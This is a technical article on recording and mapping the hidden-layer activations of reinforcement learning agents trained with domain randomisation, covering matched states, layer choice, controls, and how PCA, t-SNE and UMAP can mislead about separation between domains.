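# Diagnosing shared and domain-specific representations in reinforcement learning agents from hidden-layer activations

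## Randomised training environments and what an agent's hidden layer can hold

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Researchers often want an agent to work under conditions it did not meet in training, for instance on a real robot after practice in a simulator. A common method is to train it in many versions of the simulated environment, called domains, with different colours, lighting, friction or motor strength. The trained agent may process every domain in the same way, or it may have learned something closer to a separate routine for each, and researchers cannot tell which from its score alone. To find out, they record the activity of the agent's neural network, plot it in two dimensions, and check whether the points group by domain.

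Cartpole, a small standard task, illustrates the basic terms. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and at each step the agent pushes the cart left or right. The underlying state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start until the pole falls or time runs out. The agent receives one point of reward for every step the pole stays up. The return is the total reward from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less: Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state.

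Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of cartpole in which the agent receives pixels instead of the four numbers. Each image has 84 × 84 pixels in three colour channels. Because a single image shows no motion, they stacked three successive frames, which makes 63,504 numbers per input. Their fully trained agents averaged about 175 out of a maximum score of 200. The researchers attributed the shortfall to the two random pushes at the start of every episode, which sometimes made the pole impossible to save, and to the coarse images, which made momentum hard to identify.

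A neural network turns those 63,504 numbers into a push through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to it and passes on the result. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. For any one input, the outputs of all the units in a layer form that layer's activation vector, so a layer of 512 units gives 512 numbers, or one point in a 512-dimensional space. Slaoui and colleagues trained their cartpole agents as deep Q-networks (DQNs), whose output layer estimates the expected return from each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. In a standard DQN, the output layer receives only the last hidden layer's activations, so anything in the image that affects the choice of push must also affect those activations.

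Researchers cannot view 512-dimensional activations directly, so they project them into two dimensions, a practice that goes back to the first Atari agents. The 2015 presentation of the DQN included a map of its last hidden layer for Space Invaders, made with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. The DQN's developers coloured states from the agent's play and states from human play differently, and took the similar structure of the two sets as a sign that the representation also held for play other than the agent's own. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) developed such maps into a procedure. They recorded 512 last-layer activations for each of 120,000 game states, reduced the 512 dimensions to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most), ran t-SNE, and coloured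 the points by features such as the position of the ball or the oxygen left. In Breakout, states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the bricks lay apart from states in which the tunnel was finished. They also found a difficulty that resembled a domain problem. Breakout's second screen repeats the first except for the displayed score, and agents of the time earned around 450 of a possible 896 points, about one screen's worth. Zahavy and colleagues found that the network's estimates depended on the pixels of the score.

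### Randomising looks and randomising physics

Domain randomisation introduces such differences deliberately. The simulator draws new settings during training, typically at the start of each episode; *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) contrasts this with older methods that fix the set of variants at the outset. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images. For every training image, they drew new lights, a new camera position within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, up to ten distracting objects, and new, unrealistic textures for everything in view. They reasoned that with enough variety, the model might treat the real world as one more variation. Their model was an object detector, not a reinforcement learning agent. It located objects in 480 real webcam images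 to within about 1.5 cm on average, although all its training images for the task came from the simulator.

The technique is still common. The robot-learning system in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, and also varies the physics. The humanoid robot in *VLK* (2026) was tested on walking in a simulated laboratory with changing light and camera settings. It succeeded 90% of the time after training with full visual randomisation and 41% without any. Randomising only the lighting gave 87%, and randomising only the camera gave 48%.

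Changes of colour or lighting should not change the right action. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises this by writing an observation as o(x, e), where x is the relevant properties, such as the pose of an object, and e is the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over random draws of both. If the correct answer y does not depend on e, this encourages a prediction that ignores e. But the error is measured only on the prediction, so the hidden layers need not discard e. A network that carries the background colour through every hidden layer and then gives it no weight at the output does equally well.

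Unlike changes in appearance, changes in physics often require a robot to act differently. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics (2026)* lists mass, friction, motor strength, delays and outside disturbances among the usual properties to randomise, and a robot with a weak motor often needs different commands from one with a strong motor. Slaoui and colleagues make the same distinction, holding that visual variation should leave the policy unchanged, while an agent facing varied dynamics should learn to adjust. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) showed that recurrent policies, which carry a memory from step to step, could adapt to unfamiliar dynamics at run time. A policy that cannot tell which physics it faces has to compromise, and over a wide range of physics the compromise tends to be over-cautious. *PrivilegedDreamer*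 (2025) describes a common alternative, which is to give the policy the hidden physical settings. So if an agent's activations separate by friction or motor strength, that may be the adaptation its designers hoped for, but this would not justify separation by background colour.

### Three questions about the hidden layer

A representation is shared if the activations encode the same underlying state in the same way in every domain, so that later layers can use them in the same way, and domain-specific if the encoding differs between domains. Judging this from separate clusters on a map of the activations conflates three questions: whether the domain can be identified from the activations, whether the layer encodes the state differently in each domain, and whether the agent acts differently as a result.

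A toy layer of three units is enough to distinguish them. Let θ be the tilt of the pole in degrees, positive to the right, and suppose the agent pushes right whenever h₁ + h₂ + w·h₃ is above zero, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three activations and w is a fixed weight. On a white background the activation vector is (θ, 0, 0). The table gives some possibilities for a green background.

| Activations on green | Weight w | Domain readable? | Tilt encoded differently? | Different action? |
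|---|---|---|---|---|
| (θ, 0, 0) | any | no | no | no |
| (θ, 0, 5) | 0 | yes | no | no |
| (θ, 0, 5) | 0.1 | yes | no | yes, for tilts between −0.5° and 0° |
| (0, θ, 0) | any | yes, unless θ = 0 | yes | no |

The 5 in the third unit is a domain offset, a displacement that is the same for every state in the domain and leaves the encoding of the state unchanged. With w = 0 the offset is harmless, but with w = 0.1 it makes the agent push right when the pole leans slightly left. No map of this layer could distinguish the two cases, because the activations are identical and only the weight applied to them differs. In the last row the representation really is domain-specific, but the agent behaves identically on both backgrounds because the output layer gives the first two units the same weight.

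Overlap can also mislead. Suppose the green background gives (−θ, 0, 0). If left and right tilts are equally common, the white and green points cover the same region and a map shows a single cloud, even though the encoding is reversed and the agent pushes the wrong way on green. The failure would show in the score, but finding it in the activations requires comparing matched states, meaning the same underlying states shown in each domain.

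An agent's actions can also differ without lowering its return. Slaoui and colleagues trained agents on a 3 × 3 grid with two equally good routes to the goal. Besides its position, the agent received a number, +5 or −5, that had no effect on the task. Agents trained on both values took the same route under both in 86% of cases. In the rest, the route changed with the number. All the agents solved the task easily, and their returns would not have revealed this difference.

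### The result that prompted the question

The worry about separate routines began with studies of agents' returns rather than their activations. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) asked whether the domains produced by uniform randomisation are all equally useful for training. Their simplest test was LunarLander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently in a marked zone. They varied only the strength of the main engine, which is 13 by default; below 7.5, the task is unsolvable. One agent trained only at 13, a second on strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 20, and a third on a hand-picked hard range from 8 to 11. A fourth used their own method, which trains a second network to distinguish the agent's runs in a randomised domain from its runs in the default one, and steers training towards settings where the two look different.

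All the agents solved the task at strengths above 12. The uniformly trained agent failed at low strengths, although its training had included them. The agent trained only on the hard range did better at all strengths, even those outside its training, and the fourth agent did almost as well.

Results were similar for two simulated arms. The first had to push a puck. Friction and damping were 0.67 to 1.0 times their defaults in training and 0.5 to 0.67 times in the test, which made the puck slide further. Under uniform sampling, the agent lost good behaviour it had learned early on. The second arm had to reach a target with eight joint settings randomised, and the uniformly trained agents performed very unevenly. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a random mix of easy and hard domains lets an agent alternately learn and unlearn useful behaviour. They also ran five policies per method on real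 robots, each towards 25 goals, for 125 runs per setting, and again found that results varied less with their own method. They conclude that domain randomisation may lead to "suboptimal, high-variance policies", which they attribute to uniform sampling.

This is decent evidence that uniform sampling can train agents badly, but weak evidence about representations. Mehta and colleagues randomised only physics, and a lander with a weak engine is harder to land, so a low return there need not reflect how the network encodes the domain. They plotted the returns but did not examine the hidden layers. Slaoui and colleagues extended the concern to visual randomisation, where the task stays the same across domains. They found that the scores of randomised cartpole agents still varied with the background colour, and mapped the last hidden layer to look for the cause.

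### Variation across domains, training runs and maps

Slaoui and colleagues cite Mehta and colleagues for high variance over different randomisations, which somewhat changes the original meaning of "high variance". In Mehta and colleagues' simulated results, each point averages 25 trials, from five training seeds with five random resets each, and the band around it shows one standard deviation. A training seed fixes the random choices of a training run, so each new seed gives a separately trained agent. The band therefore reflects differences between agents and between starting positions. The variation that Slaoui and colleagues describe is how performance depends on the domain, which the same plot shows as the rise and fall of the curve with engine strength.

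Agents' average score can be the same in every domain even when each agent's score depends heavily on the domain. For example, if two of four cartpole agents score 200 on light backgrounds and 100 on dark ones, and the other two do the reverse, the average is 150 on both backgrounds. A curve of averages over domains would be flat, although every agent is sensitive to the background. The averages would be the same if two agents scored 200 everywhere and two scored 100 everywhere, but then no agent would be sensitive to the background. To measure how much the domain matters to an agent, one has to compute the spread across domains within each agent before comparing agents.

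t-SNE maps add a source of variation unrelated to returns. t-SNE usually makes random choices, which are fixed by an embedding seed. Rerunning it on the same activations with a new embedding seed can move clusters or change their shapes, even though the agent, its activations and its behaviour haven't changed. Making ten maps of one agent's activations with different embedding seeds shows how much the map depends on the seed, but it still provides evidence about only one agent.

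## Choosing which states, domains and layers to record

What a map of activations can reveal depends on the recording behind it. For one trained agent, the recording takes six steps. (Pooling separately trained agents would add differences that have nothing to do with domains.)

1. Freeze the network's weights and switch off exploratory random moves.
2. Choose the domains, and mark any that the agent did not meet in training.
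3. Collect a set of underlying states, with everything the simulator needs to recreate them.
4. Produce the agent's input for each state in each domain, and run it through the network.
5. Save the activation vector of every layer of interest, with labels for the state, domain, episode, time step, preferred action and estimated value.
6. Save the inputs too, because the controls need them.

The labels are easier to save while recording the states than to reconstruct later. For each Atari state, Zahavy and colleagues saved the value estimates, time, reward, action and a flag for the end of the game, then used these labels to colour and filter the map.

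### Matched states and separate runs

Researchers can render the same states in every domain (matched states), or run the agent separately in each domain and record the states it reaches. Slaoui and colleagues did both with their cartpole agents. With matched states, the inputs for a given state differ only in the domain settings, so any difference in the activations must come from those settings.

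The safest place to change the colour is in the simulator, before it draws the image. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022), in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions*, point out that editing a finished image can destroy information the agent needs, such as the distances between objects. They rendered every moment of their training runs twice, once plainly and once with altered colours, background and camera angle, and kept the action and reward the same for both. They did this to train more robust agents, but the same technique produces matched states for a map. If the input is a stack of three frames, all three need the new colour. Otherwise the background changes within a single input, which may never have happened in training.

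Separate runs are easier to record but harder to interpret, because the agent may reach different states in each domain. If the three-unit toy layer has activations of (θ, 0, 0) on white and (θ, 0, 0.5) on green, with a weight of w = 10, the agent pushes right on green at any tilt above −5°. When the pole leans 3° to the left, the agent therefore pushes right, which tips the pole further left. Episodes on green end early, and the pole leans left in most of their states.

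If the pole's tilt averages 0° in the run with a white background and −5° in the run with a green one, the average activation vectors are about 5 apart, compared with 0.5 for matched states. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in tilt, and the layer encodes tilt identically on both backgrounds. A researcher with only the separate runs could easily mistake a small domain offset for a second way of encoding the task.

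*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) describes a similar problem in identifying which policy produced a stretch of behaviour, where clearly different state distributions are one of the shortcuts that can make some methods look competitive. To check for this problem in a domain study, researchers can record two batches of episodes in the same domain and label them as if they came from two domains. If the two batches form separate clusters, then separate clusters for different domains are only weak evidence that the agent encodes those domains differently.

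Matched states that all come from a run in the white domain may include few of the left-leaning poles that the agent meets in the green domain. It's better to combine states from runs in several domains and render each state in every domain. Some of the resulting combinations will be situations that the agent never reaches by itself, so it's worth labelling each state with the domain it came from.

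### When separate runs are still needed

Rendering the same state in each domain doesn't help if the domains differ only in their physics. An image of a cart looks the same whatever the friction, so a network without memory produces the same activations. The agent can detect friction only from how one state leads to the next, so it has to run under each domain's physics.

*DADP* (2026) uses t-SNE to map a simulated walking robot's representations from several dynamics domains. The domains form increasingly distinct clusters as a time gap used in training grows. This separation is desirable here because the policy uses the representation to adapt to the physics. Robots with different bodies may have no common set of joint positions to match. *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) maps recordings from several robots and tasks, and finds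 that the points group mainly by task, not by robot.

When domains differ only in their physics, researchers can often match their states partially. They can start every domain from the same saved state, apply the same 20 actions, and then record the activations. The underlying states will have drifted apart by then, and that drift gives the agent its information about the physics. To limit the drift's effect on the comparison, researchers can keep only the moments when the states in different domains are still close, and take equal numbers from each domain.

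Recurrent layers also need to be recorded over a sequence of inputs, because their activations depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tested this dependence in agents that control simulated robot arms to reach for a target. They replaced the recurrent layer's memory with its average values. For one arm, the success rate of agents trained with randomised visuals and no joint sensors fell from 98% to 66%, while that of equivalent agents trained without randomisation fell only from 100% to 99%. Isolated frames with a blank memory would therefore be a poor way to map the recurrent layer of the randomised agents.

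If the domains differ only in colour, researchers can replay whole episodes to keep the states matched while the network's memory builds up under each colour. They take the states of one episode in order, render the full sequence in each colour, and feed each version to the network from the first frame. Because the agent does not choose the moves in a replay, researchers still need separate runs to see what the layer does when the agent's own mistakes shape its history.

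### Which layer to record

The last hidden layer is the usual choice because the output layer takes its activations directly as input. If the agent has separate networks for choosing actions and estimating values, the one that chooses actions matters most for behaviour. Earlier layers help locate the source of a separation between domains. A first convolutional layer applies small filters across the whole image, so a new background colour changes many of its outputs, and we should expect some separation by colour there.

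If domains separate in an early layer but overlap in the last hidden layer for matched states, the layers in between have probably removed most of the effect of colour. The early split is then no reason to suspect separate routines. Little separation early on and a clear split later would suggest that the network amplifies a difference between domains. Dai and colleagues compared four successive layers and found that their test conditions mostly mixed more in deeper layers.

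A split that disappears from the map may still exist in the layer. The toy layer's offset of 0.5 is small compared with tilts that range over many degrees, but it still ruins the policy. New inputs can also make domains look more alike. Some of the arms in Dai and colleagues' study had joint sensors, whose readings entered the network after the convolutional layers. These readings are the same for matched states whatever the colours, so adding them can reduce the relative separation between domains even if the visual features have not changed.

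A convolutional layer with 32 filters, each producing a 20 × 20 grid, gives 12,800 numbers per input. Averaging each grid reduces these to 32 but discards most of the information about where the pole is. If position matters to the task, keeping the full grids and reducing them later with PCA is safer. For any layer, the values to save are the outputs of the activation function, which the next layer receives.

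### Sampling and scaling

Each domain should contribute the same number of points. Separate runs can produce unequal numbers. For example, an agent that survives 200 steps on white and 20 on green produces ten white points for each green one. Even if the two mixed perfectly, about 91% of a green point's neighbours would be white, and a reader could mistake the shortage of green points for evidence that green has no region of its own.

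Recording successive steps of an episode adds many points but little information. If the input stacks three frames, consecutive inputs share two of them. Their activations are then likely to be very similar, and t-SNE tends to place them in a chain, so a map of a few long episodes may mainly show which points came from the same episode. Sampling states at least three steps apart avoids shared frames, but states ten steps apart can still be alike, so spreading the sample over many episodes helps more.

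The scale of each unit's activations matters because most mapping methods start from distances between activation vectors. Suppose one unit ranges from 0 to 50 and another from 0 to 1. A change of a tenth of the range adds 25 to the squared distance for the first unit and 0.01 for the second, so the first unit will dominate the map even if the output layer gives it almost no weight.

A common remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Researchers should compute both over all domains together, because standardising within each domain subtracts that domain's own mean and so removes any offset between domains. Units that never vary have a standard deviation of zero and must be removed, and the division can amplify noise in units that barely vary. Neither scaling is right for every purpose, so it makes sense to produce one map from the raw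 activations and another from the standardised ones. If the domains separate in only one map, the conclusion depends on the scaling.

### Colouring one map by several labels

The same map can support different conclusions depending on how researchers colour the points. In *CRC-RL*, Jain, Majumder and colleagues (2023) used t-SNE to map the image features of agents in three control tasks, sorted the actions into five clusters, and coloured the points by cluster. Their agents' features formed cleaner groups than those of an earlier method, which suggests that inputs leading to similar actions had similar features. Part of their training objective also encourages the network to ignore irrelevant details such as background colour, but a map coloured by action cannot show whether the network does so. Testing that would require inputs with several backgrounds and points coloured by background.

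In *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*, Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026) labelled the same features by camera position and by action. Their robot policies learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the recording problem is the same. They rendered every demonstration from 25 camera positions and sampled 500 moments per position, 12,500 in total. For each moment's features, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and measured how evenly these were spread over the camera positions and over ten clusters of actions.

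On the camera positions used in training, their network mixed views only slightly more evenly than a standard image network, scoring 2.80 against 2.71, where 3.22 would be an even spread. It was much better at grouping moments by what the robot should do next, scoring 0.83 against 1.45, where a lower score means that neighbours lead to more similar movements. Mixing across domains is of little use if the features also mix states that require different actions.

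In a domain study, it helps to colour the same coordinates by domain, action, estimated value and time step. If the domain clusters coincide with early and late time steps, they may only reflect the agent failing sooner in one domain. Matched states prevent this because each state appears once in every domain with the same time step. The action and value labels have to come from the network's response to each rendered input, because the action taken in the original episode is the same for every copy of a state. Other labels suit other comparisons. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, used t-SNE to compare learning algorithms and different runs of the same algorithm.

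### Four controls

A domain split in a trained agent's hidden layer could have causes other than randomised training. Four controls can help narrow down the cause, and all four can use the inputs already saved.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels in place of activations | The domains mix, or separate, in the layer only because they already did so in the images |
| An untrained network of the same design | The pattern comes from the network's structure and needs no learning |
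| An agent trained on one domain | The pattern appears whether or not training was randomised |
| Shuffled domain labels | The apparent grouping is no stronger than chance |

When domains differ in background colour, their raw pixels will almost always separate, because the background fills most of the image. The raw-pixel control is therefore most informative when the hidden layer mixes the domains, because it shows that the inputs did not already look alike. An untrained network applies random weights to the same images and may preserve much of the colour difference. If the trained layer separates the domains no more than several untrained ones do, there is little reason to think that the agent learned the separation. Dai and colleagues used randomly initialised networks as a baseline for their filter statistics, but not for their activation maps.

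The agent trained on one domain should have the same network design and amount of training as the randomised agent. If its activations separate by colour more than the randomised agent's do, randomisation has probably reduced the separation without removing it. A map of the randomised agent alone would suggest that randomisation had not reduced the separation. *GaussFly* (2026) makes a broadly similar comparison for drones, between its own method and a standard reinforcement learning agent whose features scatter widely when the images change. However, an agent trained only on white has never had to process green, so its activations on green may be erratic.

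How the labels should be shuffled depends on how the data were collected. With matched states, the colour labels should be shuffled among the copies of each state, which leaves the differences between states untouched. With separate runs, labels should be shuffled between whole episodes, because points from the same episode resemble each other. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times gives a range of separation scores to expect by chance. With separate runs, a score outside that range could still come from a real difference in the states visited.

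### A recording plan with numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a cartpole agent encodes states differently across eight background colours from its training range. The agent's last hidden layer has 512 units. The researcher first measures the agent's average score in each colour, then picks four colours, including the best and the worst. They run 25 episodes in each and save five states per episode, at least three steps apart. This gives 4 × 25 × 5 = 500 states from both successful and failed episodes.

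For each state, the researcher saves cartpole's four state numbers and what the simulator needs to redraw the three stacked frames. Rendering every state in all eight colours gives 500 × 8 = 4,000 inputs, and running these through the frozen network gives 4,000 vectors of 512 numbers. The activations take up about 8 MB at four bytes per number. Each input has 63,504 values, so the inputs take up about 254 MB at one byte per value.

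The researcher labels each vector with a state number from 1 to 500 and a domain number from 1 to 8, and also records the original episode, colour and time step, the network's preferred push and its two value estimates. The researcher needs the state label to check whether a given tilt and speed produce the same activations on white as on green. Each state provides 28 pairs of colours, or 14,000 matched pairs in all. Without the state label, the researcher could compare only the overall positions and shapes of eight clouds of 500 points.

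The same 4,000 inputs also go through an untrained network and an agent trained only on white, which adds two sets of 4,000 vectors. The raw-pixel control uses the inputs directly and the shuffled control only rearranges labels, so neither needs new recordings. If the agent's scores differ much between colours, 500 states per colour from its own runs are also worth recording, in a separate file, to see which situations it reaches in each colour.

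## Making a two-dimensional map of the activations and checking it

The recording plan above yields 4,000 activation vectors of 512 numbers each, and no two-dimensional map can preserve all the distances between them. PCA keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together, but they preserve longer distances much less reliably.

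A PCA map plots each vector's position along the two perpendicular directions in which the vectors vary most. This projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so a gap between two domains on the map is also a gap in the layer. Overlap on the map is weaker evidence of overlap in the layer, because the domains may separate along a lower-ranked direction. For example, an offset of 0.5 between two equally large domains has a variance of only 0.0625, while tilts with a standard deviation of 5° have a variance of 25, so PCA would rank tilt far above the offset.

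In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a small language model. They described each of 260,000 text fragments by 16 numbers, one for each of the network's attention heads. The first two PCA directions accounted for about 98% of the variance. Yet a plot of the first three directions did not show a group of space characters that stuck out like a fin on the UMAP map, apparently because the group differed from the other fragments along the fourth or a later direction.

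t-SNE has the opposite weakness. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, tested both methods on 15,500 artificial points in 50 dimensions, which formed fifteen clusters within three broad classes. On the t-SNE map, 13% of the points' ten nearest neighbours were still among the ten nearest, against practically none on the PCA map. But the correlation between original distances and map distances was 0.85 for PCA and only 0.51 for t-SNE. It makes sense to draw both.

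### How t-SNE places the points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. For each point i, the method converts the distances d to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²), summing over every k except i.

The width σᵢ controls how fast the share falls with distance. The nearest neighbour has almost the entire share if σᵢ is very small, while distant points have nearly as much as close ones if it is very large.

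Researchers choose one perplexity for the whole map, and t-SNE searches for the width σᵢ that gives each point that perplexity. The perplexity of a set of shares is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is their entropy. Thirty equal shares have an entropy of log₂ 30, about 4.9, and therefore a perplexity of 30. Unequal shares can have the same perplexity if they cover more neighbours. The widths are narrow in crowded regions and wide in sparse ones, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look about the same size on the map.

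The share that i gives to j usually differs from the share that j gives to i, so t-SNE combines them into one affinity per pair, P(i,j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n, where n is the number of points. For two points at distance D on the map, the corresponding affinity is

Q(i,j) = 1 / (1 + D(i,j)²) ÷ Σ 1 / (1 + D(k,l)²), summing over all pairs of different points.

This formula comes from the t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". It falls off more slowly than the bell curve in the formula for p, which helps fit the points into a plane. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other, compared with 513 in 512 dimensions. Leaving aside the normalising sums, a bell curve with a width of 1 drops to 1.1% of its peak at a distance of 3, while 1 / (1 + D²) takes until 9.4 to drop that low. Moderately distant points therefore end up much further apart on the map,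 which makes room for neighbours but also widens the gaps between groups.

t-SNE then moves the points to make Q match P as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(i,j) · log[P(i,j) / Q(i,j)]. A pair with P = 0.01 and Q = 0.001, meaning close neighbours that the map has torn apart, adds 0.023 to this sum. With the values reversed, the pair contributes −0.0023, and it costs something only because the Q values must add up to 1 and other pairs lose out. The objective thus punishes torn neighbourhoods heavily and false closeness lightly. In practice, as Kobak and Berens describe it, every point attracts its nearest neighbours and all points repel each other.

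During the first few hundred steps, most programs multiply every P by a constant, often 12. This stage, called early exaggeration, strengthens the attraction, so related points gather into tight clumps before the map spreads out. The programs then restore the original P. The objective has many local minima, and the one that t-SNE reaches depends on where the points started.

### How a small gap becomes an island

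Suppose an agent sees 31 very similar frames on a white background, and their activations in one layer are all at distance 1 from each other. On a green background, the same 31 states produce the same pattern of activations, shifted by 2 in a direction perpendicular to the differences within the group. Each white frame is then at distance 2 from its own green copy and about 2.24 from the green copies of the other 30 frames. All other situations are between 20 and 50 away.

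At perplexity 30, a white frame's shares must be as spread out as 30 equal shares. Its 30 white neighbours already meet this condition alone, so σᵢ shrinks towards zero, leaving no share for the green frames. With no attraction between the white and green versions of the situation, repulsion pushes them apart, and the map can show two islands even though the offset is only 4% of the full span of the activations.

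The share of a white frame's affinity that goes to green frames rises with perplexity, from about 8% at perplexity 40 to 20% at 50 and 42% at 60. It depends just as much on how many near-duplicate frames are recorded. If the researcher had recorded only six such frames per background, a white frame would have five white neighbours, and at perplexity 30 its affinity would have to spread to the green frames as well. Recording more near-duplicates can therefore split the domains on the map even though the agent and the perplexity stay the same, which is another reason to space out the sampled states.

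### UMAP and the starting positions

UMAP also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default, gives each link a weight, and arranges the points to minimise the cross-entropy between those weights and closeness on the map. The min_dist setting limits how tightly points can pack. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) notes that UMAP sets local scale by assuming that the data are spread uniformly, whereas t-SNE uses perplexity. The paper also cites an argument that UMAP repels points less than t-SNE does.

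Many users prefer UMAP because they expect it to preserve global structure, the arrangement of whole clusters, better than t-SNE does. Becht and colleagues made this case for cell biology in 2019. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, pointed out that the comparison was flawed because the methods had different starting positions. The t-SNE programs had started from random positions, while UMAP had started from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that lays out the neighbour graph and can often recover the overall shape by itself. Kobak and Linderman added t-SNE with a non-random start and UMAP with a random start, using the same three datasets as Becht and colleagues, with 320,000 to 820,000 cells each. The table lists the results for the three datasets in order; higher values are better.

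| Method and start | Correlation of map distances with original distances | Agreement between maps of subsamples and the full map |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

Informed starting layouts preserved global structure better than random ones in every comparison. With informed starts, UMAP had no consistent advantage over t-SNE, so these data don't support the claim that its algorithm preserves global structure better. In a simpler test, with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle and a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with tears. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: UMAP's updates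 act on individual links, so they refine the starting layout locally and cannot recover a global arrangement missing from it.

PCA is a good default initialization, but it can fail on curved structures. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) gives simple examples in which UMAP keeps the overall shape when initialized with a spectral method (the family that includes Laplacian eigenmaps) but loses it when initialized with PCA. *ActUp* (2023) reports that neither UMAP nor t-SNE unrolled a rolled-up sheet of points from a random initialization. If an argument depends on how the domains are arranged, a second map from Laplacian eigenmaps is worth making.

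UMAP also tends to draw denser clusters than t-SNE, with more white space between them. Kobak and Linderman note that t-SNE maps look very similar to UMAP maps if the exaggeration stays on. A wider gap between domains on a UMAP map than on a t-SNE map is therefore not evidence about the agent.

### What a t-SNE map cannot reveal about distance

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows mathematically how little a map reveals about the strength of a separation. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same domain and 9 between points in two different domains. The silhouette score compares distances within and between groups, and approaches 1 when the groups are well separated. Here the distances are 1 and 3, so the score is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44, and the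 score falls to about 0.04.

t-SNE has exactly the same solutions for both datasets. In the formula for p(j|i), adding 100 multiplies the top and every term of the bottom by exp(−100 / 2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels. The affinities do not change, so neither does anything that follows from them. Multiplying all distances by a constant has no effect either, because the widths σᵢ adjust.

Theorem 3 in the paper generalises the example. For any dataset and grouping with a well-defined silhouette score, and any ε above 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset with ε times that score and the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity. These solutions include every layout where the objective has zero gradient, so all local minima match too. Bergam and colleagues also built such an "impostor" for a real set of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE map looked essentially the same as the original's, although the impostor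 data had much weaker clusters.

The exact construction needs n − 1 dimensions for n points. It has the same effect as moving each point √50 ≈ 7.07 along its own extra axis, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two points. The 4,000 vectors from the recording plan would need 3,999 dimensions, but the layer has only 512, so an exact impostor is unlikely there.

Independent noise in all 512 units can roughly imitate adding the same amount to every squared distance. If the noise adds 100 on average, the amount typically varies by about 6 from pair to pair, which is not much less than the difference between squared distances of 1 and 9. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE also breaks the exact equality. Even after this step, Bergam and colleagues found datasets of 1,000 points in 100 dimensions that had similar maps but very different cluster strengths.

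The shift preserves the order of the distances. In the example, every point is still closer to all points of its own domain than to any point of the other, so the two groups are real and a classifier could learn to separate them. The map loses the size of the gap relative to everything else in the layer. This loss is sometimes useful because it can filter out noise.

Theorem 5 shows that t-SNE can be unstable. Any two maps it can produce from n points, however different, can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In a demonstration with 200 almost equidistant points, changes of up to 1% gave very different maps. The proof also uses nearly equidistant points, and many high-dimensional datasets come close to this condition. A histogram of the distances between a layer's activation vectors shows whether they do too.

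### Single points and outliers

One added point can also spoil a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. After they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed. In high dimensions, the mean can be closer to most points than those points are to each other. If many points are at distance 1 from each other, each lies about 0.71 from their mean. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and takes affinity away from the clusters, especially at low perplexity.

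For perplexity 1, they proved that a single added point can make t-SNE's objective identical for a dataset with a silhouette score of 0 and one with a score of 0.42. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could still change its clusters considerably. It is therefore safer to leave each domain's average activation vector out of the input and mark it on the map afterwards.

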